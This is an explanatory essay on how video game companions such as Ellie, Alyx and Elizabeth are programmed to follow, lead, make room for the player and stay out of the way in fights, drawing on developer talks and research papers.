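# How Game Companions Infer What Players Want, and What General Assistants Can Learn from Them

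## What a game companion does and what it can know about the player

A game companion is a computer-controlled character that travels with the player through a video game and helps them. It may be a person, a dog, a robot or a fairy. Some companions fight, some carry luggage or point out the way, and some mostly talk. Developers also call them sidekicks or buddies.

Companions are a kind of non-player character (NPC), which Wittmann and Morschheuser (2022) define in *What do games teach us about designing effective human-AI cooperation?* as any character in a game that the players do not control. Shopkeepers, villains and passers-by are also NPCs. Because people cooperate with game characters almost without effort but often distrust AI systems elsewhere, the two suspected that developers of other AI systems could borrow from NPC design, and reviewed 174 papers on it.

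A companion spends much more time with the player than a shopkeeper does. *Exploring the Design of Companions in Video Games* (Bouquet, Mäkelä and Schmidt, 2021) adopts a definition from earlier work by Emmerich and colleagues, which defines a companion as an NPC, human or not, that accompanies the player's character over a large part of the game and acts as a sidekick or ally. The paper rejects an older definition that also required the player to control the companion. Players control some companions more than others. Elizabeth, in the shooter *BioShock Infinite*, acts entirely on her own. Atreus, the hero's son in *God of War*, mostly acts on his own but shoots arrows when the player tells him to. In some turn-based games, the player makes every move for every member of the party.

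Games have had companions for a long time. The dungeon game *NetHack* (1987) gave players a pet, and *Fallout* (1997) gave them a dog called Dogmeat. *Ico* (2001) centred on getting a girl, Yorda, out of a castle. *MimicA* (Angevine, 2016) notes that companions differ by genre: role-playing games offer a cast of supporting characters, shooters a partner or two with some independence, and strategy games large numbers of half-independent units. In 2013 *BioShock Infinite* and *The Last of Us* each put a largely autonomous companion at the centre of a big commercial release, and *God of War* did the same in 2018. The newest kind of companion can respond to speech. *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026) describes PUBG Ally, which the Korean publisher Krafton brought to its shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds* in 2026, as a voice-enabled partner that acts alongside the player in real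 time. Allan (2026) reported in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'* that many players were sceptical from the start.

### Helper or equal

A supporting companion can differ from an equal team-mate in its abilities or in whom it helps. Bouquet and colleagues describe a sidekick as complementing the main character's skills, while an ally may have the same skills. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton observe in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* that research on companions and sidekicks usually assumes that only the player receives support, while research on partners and team-mates assumes shared goals and mutual help.

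The two tests can give different answers. In *Majin and the Forsaken Kingdom*, the companion is a huge troll-like creature that smashes obstacles on the player's command. It is far stronger than the player's character but still a helper. What a companion needs to infer depends more on whose goal counts than on who is stronger. A team-mate who shares the player's objective can reasonably pursue it independently, but a sidekick that does the same has failed, and players notice. Guckelsberger and colleagues quote a player from an earlier study who disliked a companion that "prioritises getting to the exit herself over helping [me] first".

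A character can fight on the player's side without responding to what the player does. McGee and Abraham (2010), in *Real-time team-mate AI in games*, complained that research had blurred the distinction between agents that merely fight for the same team and agents that adjust their decisions to what their team-mates do and intend. Many characters who look like companions are of the first sort. They shoot at the player's enemies in the same way even if the player has stopped playing.

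Guckelsberger and colleagues give the supporting companion three duties, meant to hold across genres. First, it should keep the player able to continue playing. Second, it should support the player's goals without hindering them, which includes staying close enough to help. Third, it should preserve itself, which comes last because it matters mainly as a means to the other two. The list is sensible, but the second duty seems to require the companion to have some idea of what the player's goals are, even if only to avoid hindering them.

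### Dyckhoff's pitfalls

Max Dyckhoff programmed the companions in *The Last of Us*, a game in which the player controls Joel, a man crossing a ruined United States with a teenage girl, Ellie. In a chapter for the second volume of *Game AI Pro* (April 2015), a book series by game programmers, he listed the common ways companions go wrong.

- The companion becomes a chore. Games have a much-disliked kind of mission, the escort quest, in which the player must keep a helpless character alive. Early versions of Ellie drifted towards this: she wandered off, picked fights and got grabbed, so the player had to drop everything and save her, according to Kill Screen's *How Ellie’s pathfinding made you love her*, a report of a conference talk by Dyckhoff.
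- The companion gets underfoot. It blocks a door, say, or stumbles about and gives away the player's hiding place.
- The companion is a mindless drone. It trails along, does nothing of its own accord and might as well be a piece of equipment.

Avoiding these problems was unusually important in this game because its story depends on the player caring about the girl. Kill Screen quotes Dyckhoff's rule as "you can never hate Ellie". His list reflects his experience with one well-received game, not a controlled comparison. It is useful mostly because it shows that fixing one problem can cause another. A companion that stays close to the player keeps out of trouble but is more likely to get in the way. Giving it more initiative makes it less like a drone, but then it wanders off and needs rescuing. To avoid all of these problems, a programmer has to vary the companion's behaviour with the situation,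 especially with what the player is trying to do.

### A player stops in a doorway

Suppose the player walks up to a doorway and stops, with the companion a few steps behind. The player may have stopped for any of several reasons, and they call for different behaviour from the companion.

| Why the player stopped | What would help | What would annoy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | A hint, or a step towards the right exit | Silence and a blank stare |
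| Reading a note on the wall | Quiet, and a clear view | A remark, or a body in front of the note |
| Waiting for the companion | Coming through the door | Politely hanging back |
| Away from the controller | Nothing at all | Setting off alone and starting a fight |

The game keeps an exact record of this scene, including the player's position and speed, the direction of the camera, every button press, the character's health, the contents of the inventory and the state of each quest (a task the game has set). The record does not include the player's intent, meaning what the player is trying to achieve now, which is the reason for the player's actions.

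*Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (Macindoe, 2013) contrasts game companions with household robots. A robot has to work out where the walls and the plates are from imperfect sensors, while a game companion lives in a virtual world whose full state the programmer can give it. Studios often choose to give it less, by simulating sight and hearing, so that characters seem believable and players feel the game is fair. The player's intentions, however, are hidden even if the programmer gives the companion everything else. In Cops and Robbers, a chase game that Macindoe used for testing, the sidekick is defined as observing the full state of the game except the human's beliefs, desires and intentions.

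The companion has only indirect evidence of what the player is doing. In the doorway, a camera that sweeps from side to side suggests that the player is lost, and a camera fixed on the note suggests that they are reading. If the view swings back towards the companion, the player may be waiting. After a full minute without input, the player has probably left. Each of these clues can mislead. Lost players also stare at notes, hoping for directions, and someone who puts the controller down halfway through a note looks the same, for a while, as someone who is still reading.

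What a player did before a pause is often better evidence of what they want than the pause itself. A player who has come through the same doorway three times in two minutes is probably lost. One who ran straight here and stopped, with the companion stuck behind a table in the previous room, is probably waiting for it. Macindoe observes that, for sidekicks in general, the only clues to the player's intentions are in the history of the player's actions, so a companion that reacts only to the current moment ignores most of the evidence.

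The companion can also act to get more evidence. In the doorway, for example, it could step forward and see whether the player moves on. According to Macindoe, a sidekick has to detect when it lacks information about the world or the player and find a way to get it, as well as understand the player's aim and plan how to help.

### The next move, the current goal and lasting preferences

"Knowing what the player wants" covers inferences on very different timescales, and a companion can be good at one and hopeless at another.

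A companion can try to predict what the player will do in the next second or so, such as step through a door, turn round or stay put. The player's position, speed and camera direction are strong clues, and the game can check the prediction almost immediately. *A Framework for Complementary Companion Character Behavior in Video Games* (2018) attempts to build a companion based on such predictions, covering both the player's next action and the state of the game.

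The player's current goal, such as finding the key, reaching the roof or reading everything in the room, lasts for minutes and explains a series of moves. The same move can serve many goals, so a companion might correctly predict that the player is about to walk through the door without knowing whether they are looking for the exit or for ammunition.

Some preferences last the whole game and perhaps carry over from one game to the next. Some players read every note, while others hate hints and would rather be lost for ten minutes. Preferences alone are weak evidence of what the player is doing at this particular doorway, but they make some explanations more likely. If the player has stopped for every scrap of paper in the past five hours, "reading" is a good first guess, though people who love notes also get lost.

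The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the companion is guessing about. A wrong guess about the player's next move causes a bump in the doorway and corrects itself in a second. A wrong guess about the player's goal may send the companion to the far side of the room for a minute. A wrong guess about a preference could cause trouble at every doorway for the rest of the game, because nothing in the game may ever contradict it. Longer-range inferences are also hard to check because the game rarely receives the right answer. Even simple factors can be hard to predict accurately. The 2018 framework describes an earlier project that tried to predict only a small set of fairly simple factors. Its predictions were so inaccurate that the researchers thought them unfit for adapting a game during play, though possibly useful as feedback to the designers.

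### How studios build companions

Most commercial companions attempt very little of this inference. Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the vast majority ran on behaviour programmed by hand, usually as a finite state machine or a behaviour tree. A finite state machine gives the character a set of modes, such as follow, wait and fight, and rules for switching between them. A behaviour tree arranges possible behaviours in branches, often in order of priority; the program repeatedly checks the conditions on each branch and runs the first behaviour that fits. Behaviour trees came from the *Halo* shooters, beginning with *Halo 2* (2004), and Macindoe describes them as standard across the industry by 2013. Both methods rely on a navigation mesh, a map that divides the walkable ground into polygons so that a search program can find a route across it.

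For example, a rule might have the companion lean on the nearest wall when the player has stood still for ten seconds. This works well for a player who has stopped to read and badly for one who is lost, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

There are good reasons to write a companion's rules by hand. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, argues that the point of game AI is to create a particular experience, which designers describe in words like "exciting" that are hard to turn into a formula for a learning program to maximise. Hand-written rules leave the designer in control, and a programmer who finds the character walking into a wall can trace the fault. Dill notes that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI. He also observes that if a character's behaviour is roughly reasonable, players invent an explanation for it, often a much cleverer one than the truth.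 They stop doing this when a character does something plainly stupid or visibly changes its mind, which people do all the time but which looks like a bug in a game character. So a companion that goes through the doorway on a wrong guess and then comes back may do more damage than one that never guessed.

Simple rules work best where a signal has one likely meaning. In many games, when the player crouches to sneak, the companions crouch too. Bouquet and colleagues give this as an example of sensitivity to context. The companions can do this without a model of the player's mind, because hardly anyone crouches for another reason. A simple rule works less well when the player stops in a doorway, since that has no standard meaning.

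Designers can also arrange the game so that the hard cases never come up, or remove the companion. *Lara Croft and the Guardian of Light*, an adventure game by the studio Crystal Dynamics, has two human players solve puzzles together. For example, Totec throws a spear into a wall, and Lara jumps onto it to reach a ledge, then lowers a rope for him. For people playing alone, the studio removed Totec and changed the gameplay so that Lara could manage without him. Macindoe takes this as evidence of how hard the sidekick problem is. Budget or pacing may have played a part, but the puzzles support his interpretation. Many had several solutions, each needing different coordination, so a computer-controlled Totec would have had to work out which one the player had in mind.

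Guckelsberger and colleagues tried to get round the goal altogether. Their companion never asks why the player has stopped. It tries to keep the player's options open, using a quantity called empowerment: the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can pass to what the agent later perceives. Empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same result, and it grows as different actions lead to noticeably different results. The companion picks the action that maximises a weighted sum of expected values:

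0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.3 × the companion's influence on what the player perceives + 0.2 × the companion's own empowerment

The middle term keeps the companion close enough to affect the player. The researchers found the weights by experiment and judged the results by watching the companion in a few purpose-built scenes of a small dungeon game, such as one where an enemy is about to shoot the player. That is weak evidence for a general method, but the idea fits the doorway case. A companion standing in the doorway blocks some of the player's moves, so the formula favours stepping aside whether the player is lost, reading or out of the room. The formula is less useful for deciding whether to speak, because the player's options in the test game were moving, shooting and waiting, and a badly timed remark takes none of those away.

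## Choosing where to stand: following, leading and guessing the player's path

A companion always has to be somewhere, so it chooses where to stand far more often than it chooses anything else. The simplest rule is to walk towards the player and stop at a set distance. Valve, the studio behind the *Half-Life* shooters, includes a ready-made component for this in Source, its game engine. According to Valve Developer Community's *ai_goal_follow*, the follower walks or runs directly towards its leader, depending on the distance between them. Designers can choose how closely it follows. With the "Sidekick" setting, which Valve used for the companion Alyx in most of *Half-Life 2: Episode Two*, she stays about 120 to 160 units (the engine's measure of length) from the player and tries to keep the player in her line of sight.

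In an open field this works well enough, because any spot at the right distance is as good as another. Indoors, a spot at that distance may be behind a wall, on the wrong side of a fence or in the only exit.

### Follow positions

In Naughty Dog's *The Last of Us*, companions choose between several candidate spots, called follow positions. The studio then adapted the system for *Uncharted 4*, an adventure game in which Nathan Drake travels with his brother Sam and other partners. *A Brain Dump of What I Worked on for Uncharted 4* (Chou, 2016), written by a programmer who worked on the later version, describes how the candidates fan out around the player and must each pass three tests for a clear, straight path. *The NPC AI of The Last of Us* (Panwar, 2022) describes the same steps for the earlier game, which uses raycasts, straight lines traced through the level to check whether they hit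 anything.

1. The program traces a line from the player to the candidate position. This rules out spots behind a wall.
2. It traces a line from the candidate position to a point further forward. This rules out spots from which the companion would soon walk into something.
3. It traces a line between the player and that forward point. This rules out spots that would separate the two of them as they move on.

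If the program didn't check the line between the player and the forward point, it could send the companion the wrong way. Suppose the street ahead splits into two alleys with a wall between them, and the player is heading for the alley on the right. A spot two metres to the player's left, just before the split, is in the open, and the way forward from it, up the left-hand alley, is also clear. But the line from the player to the forward point runs into the dividing wall, so the program discards the spot. The test relies on a prediction that the player will keep going forward for a few more steps.

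Several spots usually pass, so Naughty Dog's characters choose between them by rating them. Chou describes how this works for "posts", which are standing places that the game generates across the navigation mesh when a level loads. Designers add some posts by hand, and the game treats these like the rest. A "post selector" rates the posts for a particular purpose, such as fighting or sneaking, and the character goes to the one with the highest rating. The criteria include path length, how exposed the post is, the direction of the cover and whether other characters are in the way. In *Uncharted 4*, the rating for sneaking could also depend on whether the post was in tall grass, where the player can hide.

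According to Panwar, *The Last of Us* had 17 post selectors by the end of development, and the program multiplied each post's scores for the separate criteria. Multiplying lets a very bad score on one criterion drag down the whole rating, and a score of zero rules a post out. In an invented example, one post scores 1.0 for distance and 0.1 for safety, while another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores would favour the nearby, dangerous post by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them favours the other by 0.25 to 0.1. Panwar explains the method mainly for enemies, and his case study is a second-hand account, but Chou's description of the post system matches it on how a character chooses a post.

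Another reason Panwar gives for keeping Ellie right beside Joel is that players can then blame their own carelessness if enemies notice the pair.

### Hysteresis: ignoring small changes

A companion that keeps re-rating spots and always goes to the current best one will dither, because the best spot can change several times in a few seconds.

When Naughty Dog added climbing to *Uncharted 4*, it had a bad problem with companions switching back and forth between positions. The team had made a selector for climbing posts, so that companions would have somewhere to go when the player was on a wall. Companions used ordinary follow positions while the player was on the ground and climbing posts while the player was climbing, so when players switched quickly between the two, the companions did too. The team added hysteresis, a rule that delays a change of behaviour until the player's own change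 has lasted long enough or gone far enough. Companions then switched only after the player had changed state and moved far enough while staying in the new state.

Suppose the threshold is two metres, and a player fiddles about at a ledge before climbing it properly. The count restarts each time the player gets on or off the ledge.

| What the player does | Companion without the rule | Companion with a two-metre threshold |
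|---|---|---|
| Climbs 0.5 m up the ledge | Heads for a climbing post | Stays on the ground |
| Drops off and walks 1 m | Turns back | Stays on the ground |
| Climbs 1 m | Heads for a climbing post | Stays on the ground |
| Drops off and walks 0.5 m | Turns back | Stays on the ground |
| Climbs 6 m | Heads for a climbing post | Heads for a climbing post once the player has climbed 2 m |

With the rule, the companion changes its behaviour once, correctly, instead of five times. The rule relies only on the assumption that a player who has climbed two metres probably means to climb. That is a weaker claim than an explanation of why the player hopped on and off, and much easier to get right.

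The threshold also slows the companion's response when the player really does change. If the player in the example climbs at one metre per second, the companion starts two seconds late. A five-metre threshold would make it five seconds late, and a threshold of 20 centimetres would bring back the dithering. Because the threshold measures distance, a player who climbs one metre and hangs there to look at the view never crosses it, and the companion stays on the ground the whole time. A time limit would fix that case, but it would also send the companion up the wall after a player who had only paused.

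Chou recommends hysteresis as a general cure for flickering behaviour. The delay seems worthwhile for a companion that is only choosing where to stand, because two seconds can pass for a person's normal reaction time, whereas four changes of direction in a row look like a fault. The delay would be harder to justify if the companion had to pull the player out of a fire.

### Leading the way

A companion that leads needs to know where the player is supposed to go. In both of Naughty Dog's games, a designer provides this by drawing a curve through the level (programmers call it a spline) along the general route the companion should take. If a level has several routes, the designers draw several curves and use scripts to turn them on and off. During play, as Chou describes it, the program works out the companion's position as follows:

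1. It projects the player's position onto the curve, which normally means finding the point on the curve nearest to the player.
2. It places a reference point further along the curve. The designer sets the distance.
3. It checks whether the reference point has passed one of the curve's "wait points". If so, the companion goes to the next wait point.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the curve has wait points at 20 and 30 metres and that the reference point is always five metres ahead of the player. When the player reaches 15 metres, the reference point reaches 20, and the companion sets off for the wait point at 30.

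Now the player turns round. If the companion turned back as soon as the reference point dropped below 20 metres, a player pacing near the 15-metre mark would send it back and forth. So Naughty Dog used hysteresis here as well. The companion turns back only when the reference point is too far from the furthest wait point it passed on the way forward. If "too far" means eight metres, the reference point has to fall back to 12 metres, and the player to seven, before the companion turns back.

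The companion's speed depends on how far behind the player is along the curve. Designers place what Chou calls "speed planes" at various distances, and the companion walks, runs or sprints depending on which plane the player reaches, speeding up if the player catches up. The game also slightly adjusts the speed of the walking or running animation as the distance changes, to make the switch from a walk to a run less abrupt. Designers can turn the speed planes off where they don't want them.

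Projecting the player onto a curve discards sideways movement, which is mostly harmless. A player who steps off the route to search a side room stays at about the same point on the curve, so the companion waits, as a person might. But a player who wanders down a street parallel to the route advances along the curve just like one who is following, and the companion may set off for the next wait point with nobody behind it.

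Players may also not want a leader at all. Alyx accompanies the player in *Half-Life 2: Episode One*, and in early versions she generally led, according to the developer commentary transcribed in Combine OverWiki's *Developer commentary/Half-Life 2*. When outsiders tested the unfinished game, they much preferred to set the pace themselves, so Valve changed her to follow almost all the time. In one early level she had led the player throughout, and the designers had written a scene in which she checked a console to explain how she knew the way. Once she followed, they could cut the scene. Valve kept the principle for the next game, and David Speyrer of Valve said in GamesRadar's interview *Half-life 2's David Speyrer* that the player should dictate the pace.

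The developers also needed many playtests to find the right speed for Alyx to follow the player. They settled on one faster than the player's normal pace but slower than a sprint, so she can catch up with a player moving normally, while a player in a hurry can still get away from her.

The early Alyx also nagged players to hurry up, which they hated, so it isn't clear from the commentary how much of the trouble came from her position in front. When Naughty Dog's companions lead, they stop at wait points and adjust their speed to the player's, so the player still sets the pace. That may be why Naughty Dog could keep having companions lead while Valve largely gave it up.

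### Elizabeth's three positions

The official summary of *Bringing BioShock Infinite's Elizabeth to Life* (Abercrombie, 2014), a talk by the game's lead programmer, lists being both leader and follower among the contradictory demands on a companion like Elizabeth. The studio, Irrational Games, tried three ways to position her outside combat.

In *BioShock Infinite*, Elizabeth at first followed behind the player. John Abercrombie called this "disastrous", according to *BioShock Infinite's AI lead on Elizabeth's difficult and frustrating birth* (2014), Edge magazine's report of the talk. Players see the world through the hero's eyes, so they had to turn round whenever they wanted to interact with her. *The Last of Us* places the camera behind Joel, which makes it easier to see a companion who is beside him or a step back. A follow position that works in one game can therefore fail in another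 because the camera is different, even if the level layout is the same.

Next, the team tried to predict a spot within the player's field of view and send Elizabeth there. This also failed, though reports of the talk differ about how. Edge quotes Abercrombie as saying that she would "travel unnaturally". The Escapist's *BioShock Infinite's Elizabeth Uses Theater Technique for AI* reports him saying that prediction made her movement seem more natural but caused problems with finding paths. Simple geometry suggests why both could be true at different moments. If the chosen spot is five metres in front of the player and the player turns a quarter-circle, the spot moves by about seven metres. The player can turn in a fraction of a second, but Elizabeth has to cover that distance on foot, going around any furniture in the way.

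The version Irrational kept borrows from football, where a defender tries to stay "goal side", between the attacker and the goal. *How soccer and theater helped Irrational create BioShock Infinite’s Elizabeth* (GamesBeat, 2014) reports that the programmers likewise tried to keep Elizabeth on screen between the player and his destination. They placed fixed target positions in the world, and the game used the player's location and movement to choose where to send her. In The Escapist's example, the target is a turnstile. Elizabeth follows the path from the player to the turnstile but can move freely along it, so the player's actions still affect where she goes.

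Standing goal side needs much less prediction than the view-based method did. The program doesn't have to guess where the player will look in the next second, because a person heading for a turnstile will look towards it much of the time. Elizabeth can also be ahead without making the player follow her. Wallace (2014), in *By Your Side*, describes her as often just ahead of the player but not always close by. She also wanders off to look at things, so she doesn't seem like just a guide. In a few places, though, the designers made players catch up with her, as when she dances on a dock and asks the hero to join in.

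Players still moved in ways it didn't predict. Abercrombie complained that they behave erratically, giving the example of a player who leaps over a railing to take a shortcut. Elizabeth may have been in the right place before the jump, between the player and the stairs, but now the player is on the level below and she has to take the longer route. The program may have predicted the right destination, but she falls behind because it predicted the wrong route.

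A smaller studio met the same difficulty about a decade later. *Companion AI Improvements* (Simpson, 2023), by a developer of *Arctic Awakening*, describes Alfie, a flying therapy robot who accompanies the player. Alfie used to aim for the player's cone of vision without taking account of what was in it. In a curved hallway, he would often try to fly out of the building to reach a spot that was geometrically in front of the player. The developers fixed this by picking several possible targets and choosing the best based on the type and distance of any obstacles in the way, which is close to what Naughty Dog does with follow positions. Alfie's problem came partly from having only one target and no check on whether it was a sensible place to go.

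Other developers change the companion's position to suit the surroundings. LabGames Studio's *The Area Detection System*, the manual for a companion add-on for game developers, warns that a companion who walks in front can keep blocking the player inside buildings. The add-on sends out rays in all directions from the player and counts how many hit something. With four rays and a sensitivity of 50 per cent, two hits are enough to make the companion drop behind. In the open it can go in front again. The method takes little computation, but its fixed cut-off looks vulnerable to the ledge problem. A player who walks along the edge of a building could cross the cut-off every few steps, and the companion would need some hysteresis to avoid switching position each time.

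### Making room for the player

Even a well-chosen spot can become a bad one when the player wants it. In *The Last of Us*, characters hide by pressing themselves against low walls, and the player may need to get past a companion at the same wall. Naughty Dog solved this with "cover sharing", in which Joel reaches over Ellie, puts his hands on the wall and moves past while both stay hidden. A writer for Kill Screen had taken the pose for a fatherly gesture and was surprised to learn at Dyckhoff's talk that such touches had practical reasons.

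The pose suited Joel because Ellie and Tess, another companion, are smaller than he is. The main characters in *Uncharted 4* are all about the same size, so Chou's team thought it would look worse on them. The game is also faster, and stopping to reach over somebody would have interrupted Drake's movement. Instead, the companion crouches against the wall, and Drake steers slightly around them.

To get the timing right, the program uses the player's velocity to predict where the player is about to be. If that point falls inside a rectangle around the companion's place at the wall, the companion stops what it is doing and ducks. In a made-up example, a player moving along the wall at three metres per second will be 1.5 metres further on in half a second. If the edge of the rectangle is one metre away, the companion ducks now. If the player stops short, the companion has ducked unnecessarily,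 but few players will mind. Waiting for contact would avoid that error but cause a collision every time.

Alfie needed a similar fix. Players of the *Arctic Awakening* demo kept landing on him when they jumped off ledges or vaulted dead trees. Simpson writes that everybody laughed the first few times, but it soon stopped being funny, so the studio programmed the robot to dodge.

Doorways are harder, partly because ordinary following leads companions into them. Suppose a companion stays two metres behind the player, who walks through a door, goes two metres into the room and stops. The companion is now standing on the threshold, blocking the only way out. Naughty Dog's three path tests would not prevent this on their own, because the line from the player to the doorway is clear, and so is the way forward into the room. The tests check whether the companion can keep up with the player, so a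 separate criterion is needed to check whether the player can get past the companion.

Valve's basic follow component does not move a follower out of the way when it blocks a path. If the leader is another computer-controlled character, that leader eventually stops looking for a way through. Designers can help by marking points in the level. Valve Developer Community's *Template:Hint type table row 950* describes points that allies, including Alyx, prefer when they move out of the player's way. If there are several allies and several such points, each ally picks a different one. Designers have to place these points themselves and anticipate the doorways where players will want them.

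Other games leave it to the player to move a companion out of the way. GECK Wiki's *MoveAwayFromPlayer*, a reference page for people who modify the *Fallout* games, mentions a "Back Up" command in the companion menu that makes a companion move a short distance away. Players evidently wanted more. In February 2026, more than 15 years after *Fallout: New Vegas* came out, a modder released a small add-on for it. GGMods' *Don't Block Me* (2026) describes the add-on as a remedy for companions who block doorways. Players can shoo the companion away or briefly turn off collision and walk through it. The description calls one option coherent and the other convenient, which is fair, because walking through a companion always works but reminds the player that it isn't solid.

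Players of other games make the same complaint. In *mod that keeps npcs away from doors*, ocloki (2022) asked other *Skyrim* players for a way to keep characters about six feet from any door, and said the problem was one reason they usually played without followers. Another player suggested an add-on that turns off collision with party members. In *Stop Thralls From Blocking Doors!*, Befallen asked the publisher Funcom to make followers run on through a doorway or back up a few feet. Players could move a follower by hitting it, except on servers where the rules prevent them from hurting their own followers. These few forum posts can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that some players would rather go without a companion, or be able to walk through it, than have it block doorways.

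### Who supplies the destination

These systems infer very little about what the player wants, and what they do infer concerns only the next move. The path tests look a few steps ahead, and the hunkering rule uses only the player's position and velocity. Hysteresis adds a little history, such as how far the player has climbed since leaving the ground.

Leading and goal side require a destination, which could be much harder to infer if a level designer hadn't already drawn the curve or placed the targets. The designer assumes that the player will eventually want to reach the end of the level, so the program only has to work out how far along the curve the player is, or which target fits the player's current movement. If a player stops in a doorway to read a note, the curve still leads to the exit, and the companion can't tell from it whether the player has lost interest in leaving.

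Designers also shape levels so that this assumption holds. Valve's commentary describes an explosion that seals a café door behind the player. The studio had found that players go forward more confidently when they can't backtrack far, and the limit presumably also makes their direction easier for a companion to guess. Players slow down in a dark section of the same game, which the developers liked partly because it kept Alyx at their side. One crumbling ledge was too tricky for her to cross by the usual rules, so Valve mixed in animations scripted for that spot.

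This kind of preparation is easiest in a game with one main route, because the designers can walk it themselves and fix the places where the companion goes wrong. *Skyrim* and *Fallout: New Vegas* let players roam, so a player might need to go through any of a great many doorways. The followers Befallen complained about also stand in the doorways of players' own bases, which designers couldn't have marked because players built them after the game came out.

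## Staying out of the way in a fight

A companion can annoy players in more ways during a fight than in a quiet corridor, where the worst it usually does is block a door. If it shoots too well, it kills the enemies the player wanted to beat. If it moves around while the player is hiding, it can give away the hiding place. If it gets hurt, the player has to stop fighting to save it. A companion that hides until the fight ends avoids these problems, but players then question whether it is useful.

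In Capcom's horror game *Resident Evil 4* (2005, remade in 2023), the player, as the agent Leon, rescues the US president's kidnapped daughter, Ashley, and gets her out alive. For *Why Capcom Changed Ashley In Resident Evil 4*, Stewart (2023) interviewed the remake's directors, Yasuhiro Ampo and Kazunori Kadoi. Kadoi said that nobody wants a computer-controlled partner in the way, but that if players can forget about the partner, "it doesn't feel like you're really protecting them". He found it difficult to balance the two.

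Developers have mostly limited the companion's power, limited the harm its mistakes can do, or let the player decide when it acts. Each remedy reduces how much the companion has to infer about what the player intends.

### Ellie becomes too good

Before *The Last of Us* was released, its game director, Bruce Straley, said in Siliconera's *The Last Of Us* that the team's first job with the AI was to keep companions from getting in the way or turning the game into "a babysitting mission". The team had repeatedly taken the AI apart and reworked it.

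The early Ellie wandered off and picked fights, which was a nuisance and also contradicted the script. According to Kill Screen, the writers had not meant her to be vulnerable, but a girl who needs saving every few minutes looks vulnerable whatever her dialogue suggests. The official summary of Dyckhoff's talk *Ellie* describes the central challenge as making the character produced by the game's systems match the one in the story.

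So the programmers made her stay near Joel, where she ran into less trouble and enemies grabbed her less often. Dyckhoff also wanted her close because players easily forget a distant companion and feel alone. The team let her stab enemies in the back and occasionally throw a bottle at the head of a lunging infected enemy. She hands over a health pack only very occasionally, because Dyckhoff wanted players to see her as a helpful companion and "not an ammo dispenser".

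Once Ellie could shoot, she was so deadly that the game became too easy. The team lowered her fire rate and added an animation in which she looks indecisive. When she was off screen, they had her shoot at enemies that didn't exist.

Cutting Ellie's fire rate leaves more of the fighting to the player, but it also makes the game harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joel and Ellie face eight enemies and can each kill one every ten seconds. The fight lasts 40 seconds, and Ellie takes half the kills. If the programmers cut her fire rate to a third, she kills one every 30 seconds. The player now gets six of the eight kills, but the fight lasts a minute, so the player spends longer under fire.

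The shots at nothing deal with a narrower problem. If Ellie kills an enemy behind the player's back, the player loses a target and doesn't see her being useful. If she fires fake shots instead, the player hears her fighting and keeps the target. This works as long as the player doesn't rely on the noise, but a player who hears gunfire to the left might reasonably assume that Ellie is dealing with whatever is there.

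Naughty Dog later moved away from a similar pretence. Palumbo's *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI* quotes Anthony Newman, the game's co-director, as saying that allies in almost all of the studio's games had done "fake damage". Their bullets visibly hit enemies but did much less harm than the player's. In the sequel, an ally's bullets do exactly as much damage as the player's, so players can plan around them.

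Suppose an enemy dies after four of the player's bullets, and Dina, a companion in the sequel, has just hit him twice. If her bullets do full damage, the player needs two more. If they do a quarter of that, her two hits are worth half a bullet, and the player still needs four. A player who counted her hits and stepped out of cover to finish him off would wrongly expect two shots to be enough. A low fire rate doesn't cause this problem, because players can see how often a companion shoots. That seems a good reason to weaken companions in ways players can see.

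### Alyx puts on a show

Valve found that a companion could become more entertaining in a fight without becoming stronger. Near the end of production on *Half-Life 2: Episode One*, Alyx mostly ran backwards while shooting. In the developer commentary transcribed by Combine OverWiki, Robin Walker calls this realistic but boring. The team had her crouch and aim instead. Walker says the change made no practical difference to her effectiveness but made her much more fun to watch.

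Walker's team also wanted Alyx to grapple with enemies at close range. Games normally have to steer both characters into exactly the right positions before a joint animation can start. The team took an easier approach, in which the game monitors where Alyx and the enemies are and plays a suitable animation whenever they happen to line up. She never has to leave a sensible position for the sake of an animation, though she presumably grapples less often than she would if the game arranged the encounters.

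Ido Magal explains that Valve has Alyx more or less sit out every boss battle, partly because bosses tend to require a particular style of fighting that leaves her little to do. He also calls these fights the player's "big hero moments", which too much help would dilute. Before the last one, against a towering walking war machine called a strider, the designers separate her from the player. Afterwards she is thrilled about the victory, which Doug Wood describes as a reward because it gives players the satisfaction of knowing that somebody saw what they did.

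None of this weakening requires inferring what the player is trying to do. Valve's designers knew which fights were the big ones because they had built them, and a lower fire rate applies whatever the player intends. But the right amount of help depends on who is playing. A companion that leaves too few enemies for an expert may still give a beginner too little help to survive the same fight.

During a fight, Ubisoft's *Ghost Recon Wildlands* (2017) adjusts how much the player's companions help. An offline player leads three computer-controlled soldiers against a drug cartel. Game Developer's *Why Friendly AI Cheat in Ghost Recon Wildlands*, which draws on a talk by Mathias Rolland, describes a system called Balance of Power that changes the soldiers' damage, rate of attack and toughness. The soldiers get a boost when a fight starts. After that, they perform better when the player is better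 at avoiding damage and killing enemies.

The system measures performance, which the game can record exactly, so it still doesn't need to infer intent. It gives the most help to players who are already winning. This fits the developers' first rule, that team-mates shouldn't steal the limelight, because the squad can add to the player's success but can't easily replace it. The design would make less sense if the aim were to rescue struggling players.

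### Guards who don't see the companion

Sneaking causes a different problem, because one mistake can ruin several minutes of careful play. Suppose Joel is hiding behind a counter while a guard walks past, and Ellie runs across the guard's path to reach a better spot. If the guard reacts to her as he would to Joel, he raises the alarm, and the player suffers for a mistake they didn't make and couldn't have prevented.

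Late in development, Naughty Dog chose to have enemies ignore Ellie. Kill Screen reports that her running ahead would no longer attract their attention, and according to Newman, allies had a default mode for stealth in which enemies never saw them. Making Ellie sneak perfectly would have been hard because she has to keep up with a player who moves without warning, and the only cover may be on the far side of an open floor. She could have stayed well back, but Newman points out that players then don't feel they have an ally with them.

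This keeps Ellie from giving the player away when she chooses a bad path, though she chooses bad paths as often as before. The program only has to check whether the player is still hidden, and doesn't need to predict the player's plan.

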